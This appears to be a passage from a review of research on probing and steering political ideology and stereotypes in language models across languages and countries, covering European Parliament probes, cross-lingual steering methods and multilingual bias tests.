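Splitting the axis does not settle whether a score on each part means the same thing in two countries. The economic probe could still have a different zero point in Europe, where many conservative parties accept public health care that would count as a left-wing demand in the United States. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their appendix. They think their mainly American headlines may pull the directions towards American concepts, and that this might be why some models resisted steering on health care. They suggest adding national factors in later work.

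The four axes also leave out some issues that divide parties. Caste in India and the constitution's renunciation of war in Japan have no axis of their own, so a party's position on either issue would go unrecorded or distort its score on another axis with similar vocabulary.

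## Ideology probes outside the United States

Researchers have rarely trained ideology probes on politicians from outside the United States. The fullest attempt is Nourji's thesis, written at Brown University in April 2026, which fits the same kind of probe to members of Congress and members of the European Parliament. The thesis has not been peer-reviewed, and its three models are small by current standards, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

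### Probing the European Parliament

Voters elect the European Parliament's members country by country, but the members sit in groups that cross national borders, such as the Socialists. No cabinet needs a standing majority there to survive, so votes are less likely than in most national parliaments to split between government and opposition. That makes the Parliament a reasonable place to apply the method behind DW-NOMINATE. Hix, Noury and Roland did so and described two dimensions of voting. The first runs from left to right, and the second separates supporters of European integration from opponents.

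Nourji used the first-dimension scores of 695 people from 15 countries who sat in the European Parliament between July 1999 and May 2004. The prompt is the same as the congressional one, except that it calls each person "a politician in the European Parliament" and the reply begins "In 1999, [name] said that". All the prompts are in English, whatever the member's nationality. The probes and scoring are the same as Kim and colleagues'.

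| Best head's correlation | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116th Congress (2019–2021) | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| 106th to 108th Congress (1999–2005) | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
| European Parliament (1999–2004) | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| 116th Congress, names spelled backwards | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

The European results are too high to be luck, since with test halves of about 347 people, the best of 1,024 uninformative heads should reach a correlation of only about 0.12. The European results are still much weaker than the American ones. A probe that could only guess whether a member's score is above or below zero, and made its mistakes at random, would need to be right about 74% of the time to match Llama-2's correlation, 77% to match Qwen's and 89% to match Llama-3.1's.

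The European probes also lost more accuracy on new people than the American ones did. Between the training half and the held-out half, the best head's correlation fell by 0.133 in Llama-2, 0.075 in Llama-3.1 and 0.169 in Qwen. For the 116th Congress, the drops were between 0.010 and 0.023. The European sample is larger than the American one (695 people against 552), so a shortage of data can't explain the difference. The activations seem to contain less information about where the European politicians stand, so more of each probe's fit is noise.

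The Parliament's age alone is unlikely to explain its lower score. Its term ended almost two decades before these models were trained, so Nourji also probed the three Congresses from the same years, which scored almost as well as the recent one. Age could still matter in combination with obscurity. Joe Biden and Mitch McConnell were both senators in 1999 and stayed in the news for another two decades, which few of their European contemporaries did.

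### What the head rankings compare

In a second experiment, Nourji asked whether the same heads are informative about American and European politicians. Each head gets a score on each data set, so a Llama model has 1,024 scores for Congress and 1,024 for the European Parliament. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores is high if the heads rank in a similar order in both, even if all the European scores are lower.

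This correlation between the 116th Congress and the European Parliament was 0.85 in Llama-2, 0.92 in Llama-3.1 and 0.88 in Qwen. It was 0.95 to 0.99 between the 116th Congress and the earlier ones. It stayed below 0.25 with shuffled labels. Nourji concludes that the models have a "partially shared" structure for political ideology in the two settings.

Nourji trained a separate probe in each setting, so these figures show where in the model the information is, but not whether it has the same direction in both settings. As with the German activations rotated by 90 degrees, both probes could do well on the same head even if the American probe failed completely on Europeans. The thesis doesn't test whether the American direction puts European politicians in the right order.

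The shared heads may not be specific to politics, either. A head that retrieves facts about a named person could help predict age, nationality or profession as well as ideology. The shuffled labels don't rule this out, because a random label doesn't correspond to any fact about the person. A better control would keep the prompt and train probes to predict something nonpolitical, such as year of birth. If the resulting head scores also correlated at about 0.9 with the ideology scores, we would learn from the overlap how the model retrieves facts about people, but very little about politics.

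Nourji's main baseline is the name-only control, in which the model has to spell the names of members of the 116th Congress backwards. Head scores from this task had correlations of only 0.48 to 0.62 with those from the political prompts, which Nourji takes as a sign that political framing adds something beyond recognition of a name. But the control also changes the kind of output the model has to produce. The American and European prompts are nearly identical and both end with "said that", where the model is about to produce a statement. In the control, it is about to produce letters, so different heads may be active for reasons unrelated to politics. The correlation was at least 0.85 when the people, labels and legislature changed but the task stayed the same, compared with 0.62 or less when only the task changed. The high similarity between the scores for Congress and the European Parliament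 may therefore come largely from the shared wording.

### How much comes from the name

The name-only control, which places names in a spelling task, shows that most of what these probes detect about an American lawmaker is available as soon as the model reads the name. For members of Congress, the political prompt raised the correlation above the name-only level by 0.083 in Llama-2, 0.199 in Llama-3.1 and 0.141 in Qwen. In all three models, the probes predicted ideology better from American names in the spelling task than from European names in a political prompt, although the difference in Llama-3.1 was tiny (0.682 against 0.667).

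Nourji ran the control only on American names, so we don't know how much of the European result depends on recognising individuals. Even when a model doesn't recognise a person, it can guess their nationality from a name like Papadopoulos, which suggests Greece. This helps predict ideology because countries elect different mixtures of left-wing and right-wing members. If differences between countries accounted for a hypothetical 5% of the variance in the scores, a probe that detected only nationality could reach a correlation of about √0.05 = 0.22, more than half of Llama-2's 0.415. Anyone with the scores could compute the true percentage. Reporting the correlation separately within each country would remove the effect of nationality, just as reporting it within each party would remove the effect of party in Congress.

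### Why the European scores are lower

Nourji offers several explanations for the gap and says the results don't isolate any of them. The simplest is that English text contains much less about members of the European Parliament than about members of Congress. This would explain the low correlations and the large drop on new people, and it fits the evidence that the American probes rely heavily on names.

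If this is right, larger models should do better, because they memorize more obscure facts. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, provides some indirect support. It tests whether models can reproduce 4,788 official positions of 64 German parties. Among models from European developers, the median accuracy was 0.312 for small models and about 0.587 for medium-sized and large ones. However, party positions should be easier to learn than the views of an individual backbencher from 1999.

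American state legislators would be a good test of the obscurity explanation. They are much less famous than members of Congress but belong to the same two parties, and political scientists also compute scores from their votes. If a probe trained on them also scored about 0.5, obscurity would be enough to explain the European result.

The model might also have accurate information about the parties but not about who belongs to them. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeats an experiment by Di Leo and colleagues that tests party knowledge alone. The model is given two party names and picks the one further to the right. A Bradley–Terry model, which ranks items from many pairwise comparisons, turns the answers into a scale that researchers can compare with the Chapel Hill experts' placements. The data contain 347,801 pairs and cover every European election from 1979 to 2019, so they include the parties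 of 1999. If a model ordered those parties correctly but a probe failed to order their members, the model would be missing the link between member and party, which researchers could supply by adding each member's party to Nourji's prompt.

Language is another possible cause. Much of what has been published about a Portuguese member is in Portuguese, and an English prompt may not retrieve it. Nourji suggests that broader multilingual training may have helped Llama-3.1, but notes that Qwen-2.5 had similarly broad training and scored only 0.458. Repeating the prompts in each member's own language would help test this explanation. If Portuguese prompts raised the correlation among Portuguese members, language would be at least part of the cause. Comparing British and Irish members with the rest would be less conclusive, because there is also more English text about them.

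Switzerland offers an even cleaner test because its politicians share one parliament but work in several languages. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) computes a left–right scale from the votes of 225 members of the National Council between 2015 and 2019. It compares the scale with models' written predictions, not their activations, but the same scores could serve as labels for a probe. A researcher could then write prompts about all 225 members in German, French and Italian, so that only the language changed. Data from other national parliaments would need more care, because in many of them the first dimension of DW-NOMINATE mainly separates government from opposition. *Affective Polarization Amongst Swedish Politicians* (2025) applies DW-NOMINATE to ten years of Swedish votes and treats that dimension as left–right. Only 61 of its 78 politicians had sat in parliament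 during the period, which is too few to train a reliable probe but could be enough to test one.

Nourji also suggests that the European left–right axis differs from the American one. This explanation is harder to accept because the European probes were trained on European scores, so they could learn different weights if Europeans group issues differently. The difference would lower the correlation only if the model represented these politicians mainly in American terms and kept little of the information needed to predict the European scores.

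A more likely problem is that the European ranking takes more information to reproduce. In Congress, each member's party is enough for a correlation of 0.75 to 0.87, whereas in the European Parliament a model needs information about the positions of dozens of national parties. To measure the correlation that group membership alone would give, a researcher could replace each member's score with the group average and correlate the result with the original scores.

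The Parliament's second dimension, support for European integration, could add to the errors. Some members, such as Nigel Farage, are known mainly for opposing integration. If a model associates this opposition with the right, it would place left-wing opponents of integration, including many communists, too far to the right, and a probe might not fully correct this. The data set contains scores for both dimensions, but Nourji probed only the first. If the left–right probe's errors correlated with members' integration scores, that would be good evidence that the model mixes the two dimensions.

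Obscurity is the best supported of these explanations, but only because there is even less evidence for the others. Nobody has yet run the tests that would distinguish between them.

### Probes for parties in six countries

*Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2025) studied six German parties in 14 models without using a left–right scale. The training texts came from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that helps voters compare their views with the parties'. Each party explains its position on a list of political statements, and the researchers trained one linear probe per party to tell its explanations from those of the other five.

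*Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to seven models and to parties or candidates in the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. On held-out texts, the probes had F1 scores above 96%, which means they missed few of a party's texts and rarely attributed other texts to it.

The aim of both studies was to simulate voters. Besides its attention heads, each layer of a model has a feed-forward part, which adds a weighted mixture of fixed vectors to the activations. Ball and colleagues looked for the vectors that pointed most strongly along or against a party's probe direction. They then reversed each vector's contribution and kept it only if this made the party's name less likely to appear in the output. They described imaginary voters to the model, in German or Dutch where appropriate, and measured how strongly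 each description activated each party's vectors. The estimates were often closer to real election surveys than the model's own predictions were, though the gains varied by country and type of voter.

The activations therefore contain information about parties outside the United States, at least in these five other countries. But a probe can recognise a party's texts without representing its politics, since parties have favourite phrases and may mention themselves by name. The vectors that Ball and colleagues list for Qwen3-14B give some reason to worry about this. One way to interpret a vector is to list the words or word fragments it makes most likely. For New Zealand's Labour Party, the list includes "socialist" and "socialism". For the Liberal Party of Canada and Britain's Liberal Democrats, the top five fragments are identical and include "raries" and "RARY", apparently the ends of "libraries"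 and "LIBRARY". These vectors seem to respond to the letters "lib" rather than to liberalism. The selection method may favour such vectors, because it keeps those that make the party's name more likely.

Neither study applies one country's probes to another country's parties. One easy test would be to check whether the probe for Germany's Social Democrats scores statements by British Labour higher than statements by the Conservatives. If it did, the probe would have picked up something more general than one party's vocabulary.

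### The missing zero-shot test

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have applied a probe trained on members of Congress, without retraining, to individual politicians from another country. Kim and colleagues' supplementary test on 411 foreign parties comes closest, but party names, unlike the names of individuals, often include words such as "socialist" or "conservative" that indicate their politics. Most later work has addressed other questions. *The Amplifying Mirror* uses 190,491 tweets, all by members of Congress, and Zhang's thesis of May 2026 extends the American direction to images. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) cover many languages, but they rely on the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire, and their purpose is steering.

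The simplest version of the missing test needs no new data. For a given head, a researcher would multiply the weights learned from Congress by the activations that Nourji recorded for members of the European Parliament:

ŷ = θ_US · x_EP

The Spearman correlation between these predictions and the European scores would show how well the American direction orders European politicians. In Llama-3.1, the best probe trained from scratch on Europeans reached a correlation of 0.667. A result close to that would mean that the American direction works about as well, while a result near zero would mean that the same heads store the two kinds of ideology in different directions.

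That test would still depend on whether the model knows each politician's name. Speeches avoid this problem because the model can read what the politician said. The best source is probably ParlaMint, a collection of debates from 29 national and regional parliaments. Çöltekin and colleagues built their left–right data set from it. Their data set has about 2,000 test speeches for most parliaments, with machine translations into English. No speaker appears in both the training and the test set, and a placeholder replaces the party names that ParlaMint lists. ParlaMint has left or right labels from Wikipedia and, for many of the parties, Chapel Hill scores, so researchers can test economic and cultural positions separately.

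Speeches contain some information about ideology. In *Multi-aspect Multilingual and Cross-lingual Parliamentary Speech Analysis*, Miok, Hidalgo-Tenorio and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a multilingual language model separately on ParlaMint speeches from each of six countries. It distinguished moderate left-wing from moderate right-wing speakers with an accuracy of 0.58 in France and 0.70 to 0.84 in the other five. Accuracy was highest in Slovenia, where the simple classifier of Çöltekin and colleagues did worse than guessing. A stronger model may explain part of the difference. But Miok and colleagues split the speeches at random, so the same person could appear in both the training and test data, and the model could succeed by recognising the speaker.

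To run a zero-shot test on ParlaMint, a researcher would train a probe on speeches in Congress, using each speaker's DW-NOMINATE score as the label. A probe trained on names would be unsuitable because the test would then change both the kind of input and the country. The researcher would choose the head using only American speeches, then apply the probe unchanged to several sets of speeches.

| Speeches | What changes from the training data |
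|---|---|
| Congress, new speakers | Only the speakers |
| Congress, translated into Polish | The language |
| British Parliament | The country |
| Polish parliament, translated into English | The country |
| Polish parliament, in the original | The country and the language |

If the probe worked on the translated Polish speeches but failed on the originals, the problem would be language. If it failed on both and on the British speeches, the likely cause would be the American label or a difference between how politicians speak in Congress and in the other parliaments. Training a fresh probe on each parliament's own speeches would show how much ideological information a probe could find there.

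Everyone in a party has the same label, so the number of parties matters more than the number of speeches. With six parties, a Spearman correlation has to reach 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level, so a convincing result would need data from many parliaments.

Researchers would also need to check that the probe is detecting ideology and not whether the speaker's party is in power. Çöltekin and colleagues also trained their simple classifier to separate government from opposition speeches. In Hungary, it scored 84.9 on this task but only 55.8 on separating left from right. In Poland, it scored 75.6 and 45.4. The data set labels speeches from 25 parliaments as government or opposition, so researchers can compare left and right within each group where both groups include left-wing and right-wing parties.

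Machine translation could also distort the results. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes a study by Lerner and Yvon of how well language models translate speeches from the European Parliament. The models translated speeches by the traditional parties of left and right better than those by the radical left, the far right and the Greens. If ParlaMint's translations have a similar flaw, a probe could fail on the parties that should be easiest to place.

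The European Parliament's debates offer a way round this problem. Between 1999 and 2004, professional translators translated the speeches into the other official languages. Hix, Noury and Roland scored the votes of the same speakers, so each speech could be labelled with its speaker's own score instead of a party's. A researcher could apply the American probe to the same speech in, say, English, Finnish and Greek. The politician and the score would be the same, so any difference between the readings would come from the language or the translation.

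## Changing political views in one language and measuring them in another

Probes alone can't show whether a political representation has the same effect in every language. To test that, researchers use English material to change a model's political views, by retraining or steering it, and then check whether its answers in other languages also change. The natural baseline is the effect of the same intervention in English, where the results are mixed.

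### The American direction within English

Zhang's experiments of 2025 steered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters along directions learned from DW-NOMINATE scores. The probes were of the same kind as in the congressional study. For each selected attention head, Zhang replaced the activation x with

x + ασθ

Here θ is the probe's list of weights, σ is the usual spread of activations at that head, and α sets the strength, from −30 (liberal) to +30 (conservative).

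In one task, the models classified 240 policy statements as leaning liberal or conservative. GPT-4o-mini had written the statements in the names of 40 members of Congress. Llama-2 labeled most of them conservative when Zhang steered it to the left and liberal when Zhang steered it to the right, as if its own standpoint had moved. Llama-3.1 mostly did the opposite, labeling more statements liberal when steered to the left. Zhang attributes this to the model treating its own ideology and its perception of bias as one dimension. It's also possible that steering to the left simply made the word "liberal" more likely.

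| Correlation between α and the average label, by number of heads steered | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

A negative value means that steering to the left produced more conservative labels. The numerical coding Zhang gives for the labels would produce the opposite sign, so one of the two is probably a mistake. Each correlation is calculated from only seven values of α, so anything weaker than about 0.75 could be due to chance. A value near −1 means that the labels moved steadily with α, but it doesn't measure how many of them changed.

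Steering affected simulated voting differently. Zhang asked the models whether a liberal or a conservative would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The liberal voted for Biden almost regardless of steering. For the conservative, steering to the right made Llama-2 choose Biden *more* often, made Llama-3.1 choose Trump more often, and had little effect on Qwen. Zhang concludes that voting depends on factors only partly aligned with the probed direction. The prompt may also limit the effect of steering, since it states the voter's politics. Llama-2 also rewrote the 240 statements to make them neutral, but its rewrites slanted in the direction of the steering.

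So one direction can have opposite effects on two tasks in a single language. If steering changes a model's English essays but not its answers to a Turkish questionnaire, the difference may come from the change in task rather than the change in language, so a comparison between languages has to use the same task in both.

### English training, five languages

Weeber and colleagues met this condition with 239 statements from European voting advice websites, which exist in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They asked 15 models whether they agreed with each statement and kept the six whose answers were reasonably stable under rewording. Overall, the political stance of the answers did not differ significantly between English and any other language. Answers in German, Spanish and Italian were somewhat more favourable to environmental protection, but answers differed much more between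 models than between languages.

This uniformity may arise because a model has one set of opinions for every language, or because it has a separate set for each language and these happen to match. To find out which, Weeber and colleagues changed the opinions in English alone and measured them again in all five languages.

The researchers used direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes one of two possible answers to a prompt more likely relative to the other. The prompts contained 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from party manifestos originally written in English. To produce a left-wing model, they rewarded agreement with the left-wing statements and disagreement with the right-wing ones, and they reversed the rewards to produce a right-wing model. They did this with Phi-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B.

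On most issues, the models' opinions moved by nearly the same amount in all five languages. Rightward training had the larger effect, because both models had started on the left. The only significant difference between languages was on the welfare state, in the right-trained Llama-3.1. In a smaller check, the models wrote opinionated summaries instead of choosing an answer. The left-trained versions wrote the most left-wing summaries and the right-trained versions wrote the least left-wing ones, but almost all the models still leaned left.

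This is strong evidence against separate opinions for each of these languages. A general habit of agreeing can't explain the result, because the training rewarded agreement and disagreement equally often. To shift in German, a model must at least distinguish left-wing German statements from others. But the experiment doesn't show which part of the model's computation the retraining changed. It may have altered a political representation that the languages share, or a later step that converts any view into "agree" or "disagree". Weeber and colleagues say that their results don't support a specific conclusion about the mechanism.

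All five languages are also Western European and have plenty of text online. The researchers point to earlier work on cultural values, in which differences among twelve languages remained after fine-tuning. They leave open whether the results differ because of the languages chosen or the subject studied.

### Why the same model looks uniform in one study and varied in another

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* seems to contradict this. It tested seven models on the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the surrounding instruction. In every model, both the economic and the social scores differed significantly between languages. English answers tended to be among the most left-wing and libertarian, while Turkish and Slovenian answers often stayed closer to the centre or the right. In the larger Aya-Expanse model, 53 of the 91 language pairs differed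 significantly on the social axis and 44 on the economic one.

Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies. Weeber and colleagues found that, before the political training, its answers did not differ significantly between their five languages on any issue. In *Multilingual Political Views*, four of the ten pairs of those same languages differ on the social axis. The studies use different questionnaires, but the difference in results may owe more to what each statistical test counts as one observation. Weeber and colleagues count each statement, and a model's answers vary enormously from one statement to the next. *Multilingual Political Views* counts each whole questionnaire completed under one wording, and those totals vary much less.

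Suppose German answers sit 0.5 points to the left of English ones on a scale from −10 to +10. If a researcher compares 30 statements per language, and the scores have a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of the difference is

5 × √(2/30) ≈ 1.3

The gap of 0.5 is invisible. With 11 questionnaire totals per language and a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is

0.3 × √(2/11) ≈ 0.13

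Now the same gap is almost four standard errors wide. Both published results are therefore compatible with a small but steady offset between languages.

Larger models usually had more pairs of languages with significant differences. *Multilingual Political Views* interprets this as a more finely differentiated representation of ideology across languages. But the larger Aya-Expanse model's positions in different languages lie closer together than the smaller one's. If larger models answer more consistently from one wording to the next, smaller gaps between languages become significant, which could also explain the finding.

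### Steering other languages with an English direction

The same study then steered Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers recorded activations for 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts. At each attention head, they subtracted one group's average from the other's and scaled the result to length 1. They multiplied each head's vector by a strength α and the head's usual spread, then added it at the 256 heads that best separated the two groups, a quarter of the total. In English, the compass position moved to the intended side under all 11 wordings.

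They applied the same vectors, without alignment, to Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French prompts. According to the study, the political position shifted in these languages too, but it shows the shifts only in plots. It gives numbers for a side effect, answers that became irrelevant or turned into refusals. At α = 25, the average number of these unusable answers was as follows:

| Language | Before steering | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
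|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

The test has 62 statements, and the Turkish position after liberal steering is based on fewer than half of them. The researchers suggest that differences in the amount of training data may be responsible. This explanation doesn't fit the table well, because Llama-3.1 officially supports French but not Slovenian, yet Slovenian was almost unaffected.

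An English direction can evidently push answers in another language the intended way, but its overall effect isn't the same as in English if it also stops the model from answering. The study didn't include a comparison with random steering vectors of the same length, which would have shown how much of the damage any disturbance of that size would cause.

### Aligning the directions first

*Bias Beyond Borders*, from January 2026, starts from the opposite premise. It argues that steering fails across languages because each language encodes ideology along its own direction, so that researchers must align the directions before they intervene. Its method, Cross-Lingual Alignment Steering, works roughly like this:

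1. The researchers turn Political Compass statements into pairs with opposed political content. They keep a pair only if the two sentences have a cosine similarity below 0.15 according to a separate model that measures similarity of meaning.
2. In each language and layer, they fit a logistic regression that separates the two sides. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give that language's direction.
3. They rotate each language's activations onto the English ones, as in Procrustes alignment.
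4. In the shared space, they subtract politically biased activations from neutral ones and average the differences over all languages. The result is a single steering vector v.
5. While the model writes, they apply v with a strength that depends on how certain the model is of its next word.

The strength in the last step is

γ = γ_max (1 − u), where u = −(1 / log K) Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of option k, and u runs from 0 (the model is certain) to 1 (all K options are equally likely). The method is meant to correct confident answers strongly and leave uncertain ones alone. How well this works depends on K, which the paper doesn't define. Suppose a model gives "agree" and "disagree" a probability of 0.5 each. If K counts the four possible answers, u is 0.5 and the model receives half the maximum correction. If K is the size of a 32,000-token vocabulary, u is only 0.07 and the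 model receives 93% of the maximum. The researchers acknowledge that confidence about a word may not reflect ideological certainty.

The filter in the first step is also questionable. "Taxes should rise" and "taxes should fall" are similar because they share a topic, so a threshold of 0.15 would tend to discard the pair. The remaining pairs probably differ in subject or style as well as politics.

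#### What the scores show

*Bias Beyond Borders* reports an average score for each of 32 languages before and after steering, on a scale where negative means left or libertarian and positive means right or authoritarian.

| Language | Before | After | Share of the score that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | −2.49 | −0.78 | 31% |
| Persian | −2.17 | −0.68 | 32% |
| English | −1.10 | −0.37 | 33% |
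| German | −0.71 | −0.24 | 34% |
| Thai | 1.36 | 0.46 | 34% |
| Xhosa | 2.02 | 0.73 | 36% |
| Zulu | 2.62 | 0.90 | 34% |

The distance between the two most extreme languages fell from 5.1 points to 1.7 because all 32 languages moved towards zero. Each kept its sign and between 31% and 44% of its original score. A single push along a left–right axis should instead move every language in the same direction, so if it moved English right to zero, it should also move Zulu further right. The confidence intervals also shrank to between half and two-thirds of their original width, so answers to different statements moved closer together.

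A vector that makes the model less emphatic about everything would produce this pattern. Since v is the difference between neutral and opinionated activations, it may well be such a vector. If so, the results are weak evidence on whether "left" has the same direction in Zulu and English. A damaged model's scores would also drift towards zero, and the paper's quality measures (length, coherence and variety of words) don't show whether the model still responds to the content of each statement.

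The scores may measure more than ideology. The researchers convert agreement into a positive number and disagreement into a negative one, weighted by strength and confidence, but their description doesn't mention reversing the sign for statements where agreement is the left-wing answer. Without that step, the average would partly measure how readily the model agrees. Zulu, Xhosa, Tsonga and Thai have the four highest scores, and a tendency to agree in languages the model handles poorly could explain some of them.

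#### Do unaligned directions fail?

The paper doesn't test this directly. It mainly compares Cross-Lingual Alignment Steering with an ensemble of vectors built separately in each language, which combines directions from several layers. Cross-Lingual Alignment Steering outperformed the ensemble, especially in Asian languages, according to the plots. But the ensemble uses each language's own direction, so its weaker results don't show that an unaligned English direction fails. Cross-Lingual Alignment Steering also pools data from all languages and adjusts its strength word by word, and either feature could explain its advantage. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on figurative speech, a simple average over other languages often worked as well as a language's own direction.

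In *Multilingual Political Views*, unaligned English vectors shifted answers in four other languages, which counts against the strong claim that steering across languages requires alignment. It is still plausible that alignment makes steering cleaner, and the lost Turkish and Romanian answers show there is much to improve.

The formulas in *Bias Beyond Borders* add to the doubt. A vector computed in English coordinates has to be rotated back before it fits Zulu activations, but the printed equation applies v unchanged in every language. It also subtracts v, which would move activations away from neutrality, since the paper defines v as pointing towards it. The code may handle both correctly. If it also leaves v unrotated, though, the method's success would be evidence that the languages were roughly aligned from the start.

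A direct test would steer one model in Turkish with four vectors of equal length: the English vector, the same vector rotated into Turkish coordinates, one built from Turkish text, and a random one. The researcher would report the political shift and the number of unusable answers for each vector.

### Whether the languages ought to agree

*Bias Beyond Borders* acknowledges that using English as the reference may leave an English-centred bias, especially for distant languages. It also notes that the Political Compass Test reduces politics to two axes and that the steering experiments covered only models of about 7 billion parameters. A more basic objection is that the method removes differences between languages without establishing whether they are errors.

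Weeber and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of how a good model should behave. Because public opinion differs between countries, they treat the models' uniformity as a lack of diversity.

Whether a model should give the same political answer in every language depends largely on the question. If someone asks whether Germany should raise its top rate of income tax, the answer shouldn't change because they wrote in Turkish. If someone asks whether the state spends too much on health care without naming a country, the language is a clue to which country they mean, and a different answer may be right. But it's a weak clue, because countries that share a language can have very different political centres. The benchmark behind *Bias Beyond Borders*, for example, pairs Spanish with Spain, Mexico, Colombia, Argentina, Peru and Venezuela. A prompt that names the country would be a far better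 basis for local answers than the language alone.

Political Compass statements are mostly general, so they fall somewhere between these two cases. The paper says its method preserves the direction of a stance "where culturally grounded". However, the scores for Spanish and Uzbek, which started very close to zero, also kept their signs and shrank by a similar proportion. The results therefore don't show whether a difference between languages is cultural or an artifact of translation.

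Zero is also an arbitrary target. It is the point at which answers to a 2001 questionnaire balance out, and the centre of any given electorate may lie elsewhere.

### A shared map with a shift for each language

Most of these findings would make sense if a model had one political map for all languages and each language moved every position on it by a fixed amount:

score = m(political view) + s(language)

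The best support for this idea comes from *Navigating the digital spectrum* by Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026). They gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format for each condition. They also reversed the answer order and labels in a balanced way, so that a model that ignores the statements scores zero. Without this, a model that always picks the first option would score +4.36 on the social axis and look markedly authoritarian.

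The researchers ran the test without a persona and with five personas: one for each corner of the compass, such as libertarian left, and a centrist. Changing the language often moved a position by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on the scale from −10 to +10, but usually left the personas in the same order. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could shift positions about as much as French or German, so there was no simple divide between languages with little training text and those with much. Debevc and colleagues conclude that the models probably apply a broadly shared ideological representation rather than a separate one for each language.

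A fixed shift would explain why Weeber and colleagues found that English training carried over to other languages, since the training would have changed m, which all languages share. It would also explain why *Multilingual Political Views* detected differences by repeating the questionnaire under many wordings. But a fixed shift affects only where each language starts, so it doesn't explain why the languages responded differently to the same vector, which suppressed many answers in Turkish and few in Slovenian.

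The order of the personas is also an easy test to pass. In Gemma-3-12B, the average economic score was −7.42 for a Marxist persona and +6.94 for a free-market one. No shift of 0.8 could reverse positions more than 14 points apart. A language could also stretch the map instead of just moving it:

score = k(language) × m(political view) + s(language)

If k were 1 in English and 0.7 in Persian, the personas would keep their order in Persian but be closer together. A stretch like this breaks both metric and scalar equivalence, whereas a shift breaks only scalar equivalence. Debevc and colleagues analysed each persona separately because some languages might produce more extreme answers than others, so part of the 0.5 to 0.8 points may be due to stretch. Their data cover six conditions in 14 languages, which gives 84 average positions per model on each axis and should be enough to compare the two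 formulas.

The shared map is an inference from outputs. Debevc and colleagues described each persona in the prompt and read the probabilities of the answers, not the model's internal activations. A model with 14 separate maps, each placing Marxists to the left of free-marketeers, would produce the same order. The English training experiment is harder to explain with separate maps, but it also measured only answers. Steering with English vectors is the most direct evidence that the languages share something inside the model, but it was tested on only one model and four other languages, without a random control.

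A political map shared by all languages may still fit some countries poorly. The personas worked least well for the authoritarian left. Excluding the smallest model, which answered at chance level, 74% of economic answers moved left as requested, but only 48% of social answers moved in the authoritarian direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. In a related English test, the models almost always answered, so refusals were not the cause there. Debevc and colleagues suggest that this combination may be rare in the training data, that safety training may have altered it, or that the questionnaire's definition of it may differ from the models'. Voters who combine left-wing economics with traditional or authoritarian views are common in post-communist Europe and China, and a model could misrepresent them in the same way in all 14 languages while appearing consistent.

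## Stereotypes: shared categories, local content

A stereotype links a social group to an attribute, as in "boys are good at maths" or "old people can't use smartphones". The group, the attribute and the link between them could each transfer between languages or societies. A model might represent "old person" and "bad with technology" the same way in English and Turkish, but associate the two only in English. Researchers could call a probe for any of these a stereotype probe, so it matters which one they trained.

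| Part | What a probe would predict | What can differ between societies |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Whether a text is about an old or a young person | Which groups people distinguish, and whom a label brings to mind |
| Attribute | Whether the person is good or bad with technology | What counts as good or bad |
| Link | Whether the model makes "struggles with phones" likelier for the old person than for the young one | Whether people hold the belief at all, and how strongly |

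The link is the part most likely to be local, since every society has old people but beliefs about them vary.

### Stereotyped answers in four languages

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin et al., 2026) is the most detailed study of stereotype probes in several languages. It examines three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, using questions from MBBQ, a bias test with the same items in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. The items cover age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation.

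In one item, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab by phone, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The story doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is that one cannot tell. Llama-3.1-8B gave that answer in Turkish but chose the grandfather in English, Spanish and Dutch. When a longer version added that the grandson was struggling with the app, the model correctly chose the grandson in English, Spanish and Turkish but still chose the grandfather in Dutch.

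The researchers used only the longer versions for the probes. They turned each item into two texts, one ending with the correct answer and the other with the stereotyped answer. They averaged each layer's activations over the whole text and trained a logistic regression to tell the two kinds of text apart. They measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, which is about 0.5 for random guessing.

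| Model | Peak macro-F1 | Layer of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.845 | 15 of 32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.894 | 21–23 of 36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.899 | 21–23 of 42 |

The probes' scores varied more between social categories than between languages. Socioeconomic status was the easiest category and sexual orientation the hardest. With shuffled labels, the probes scored between 0.494 and 0.498.

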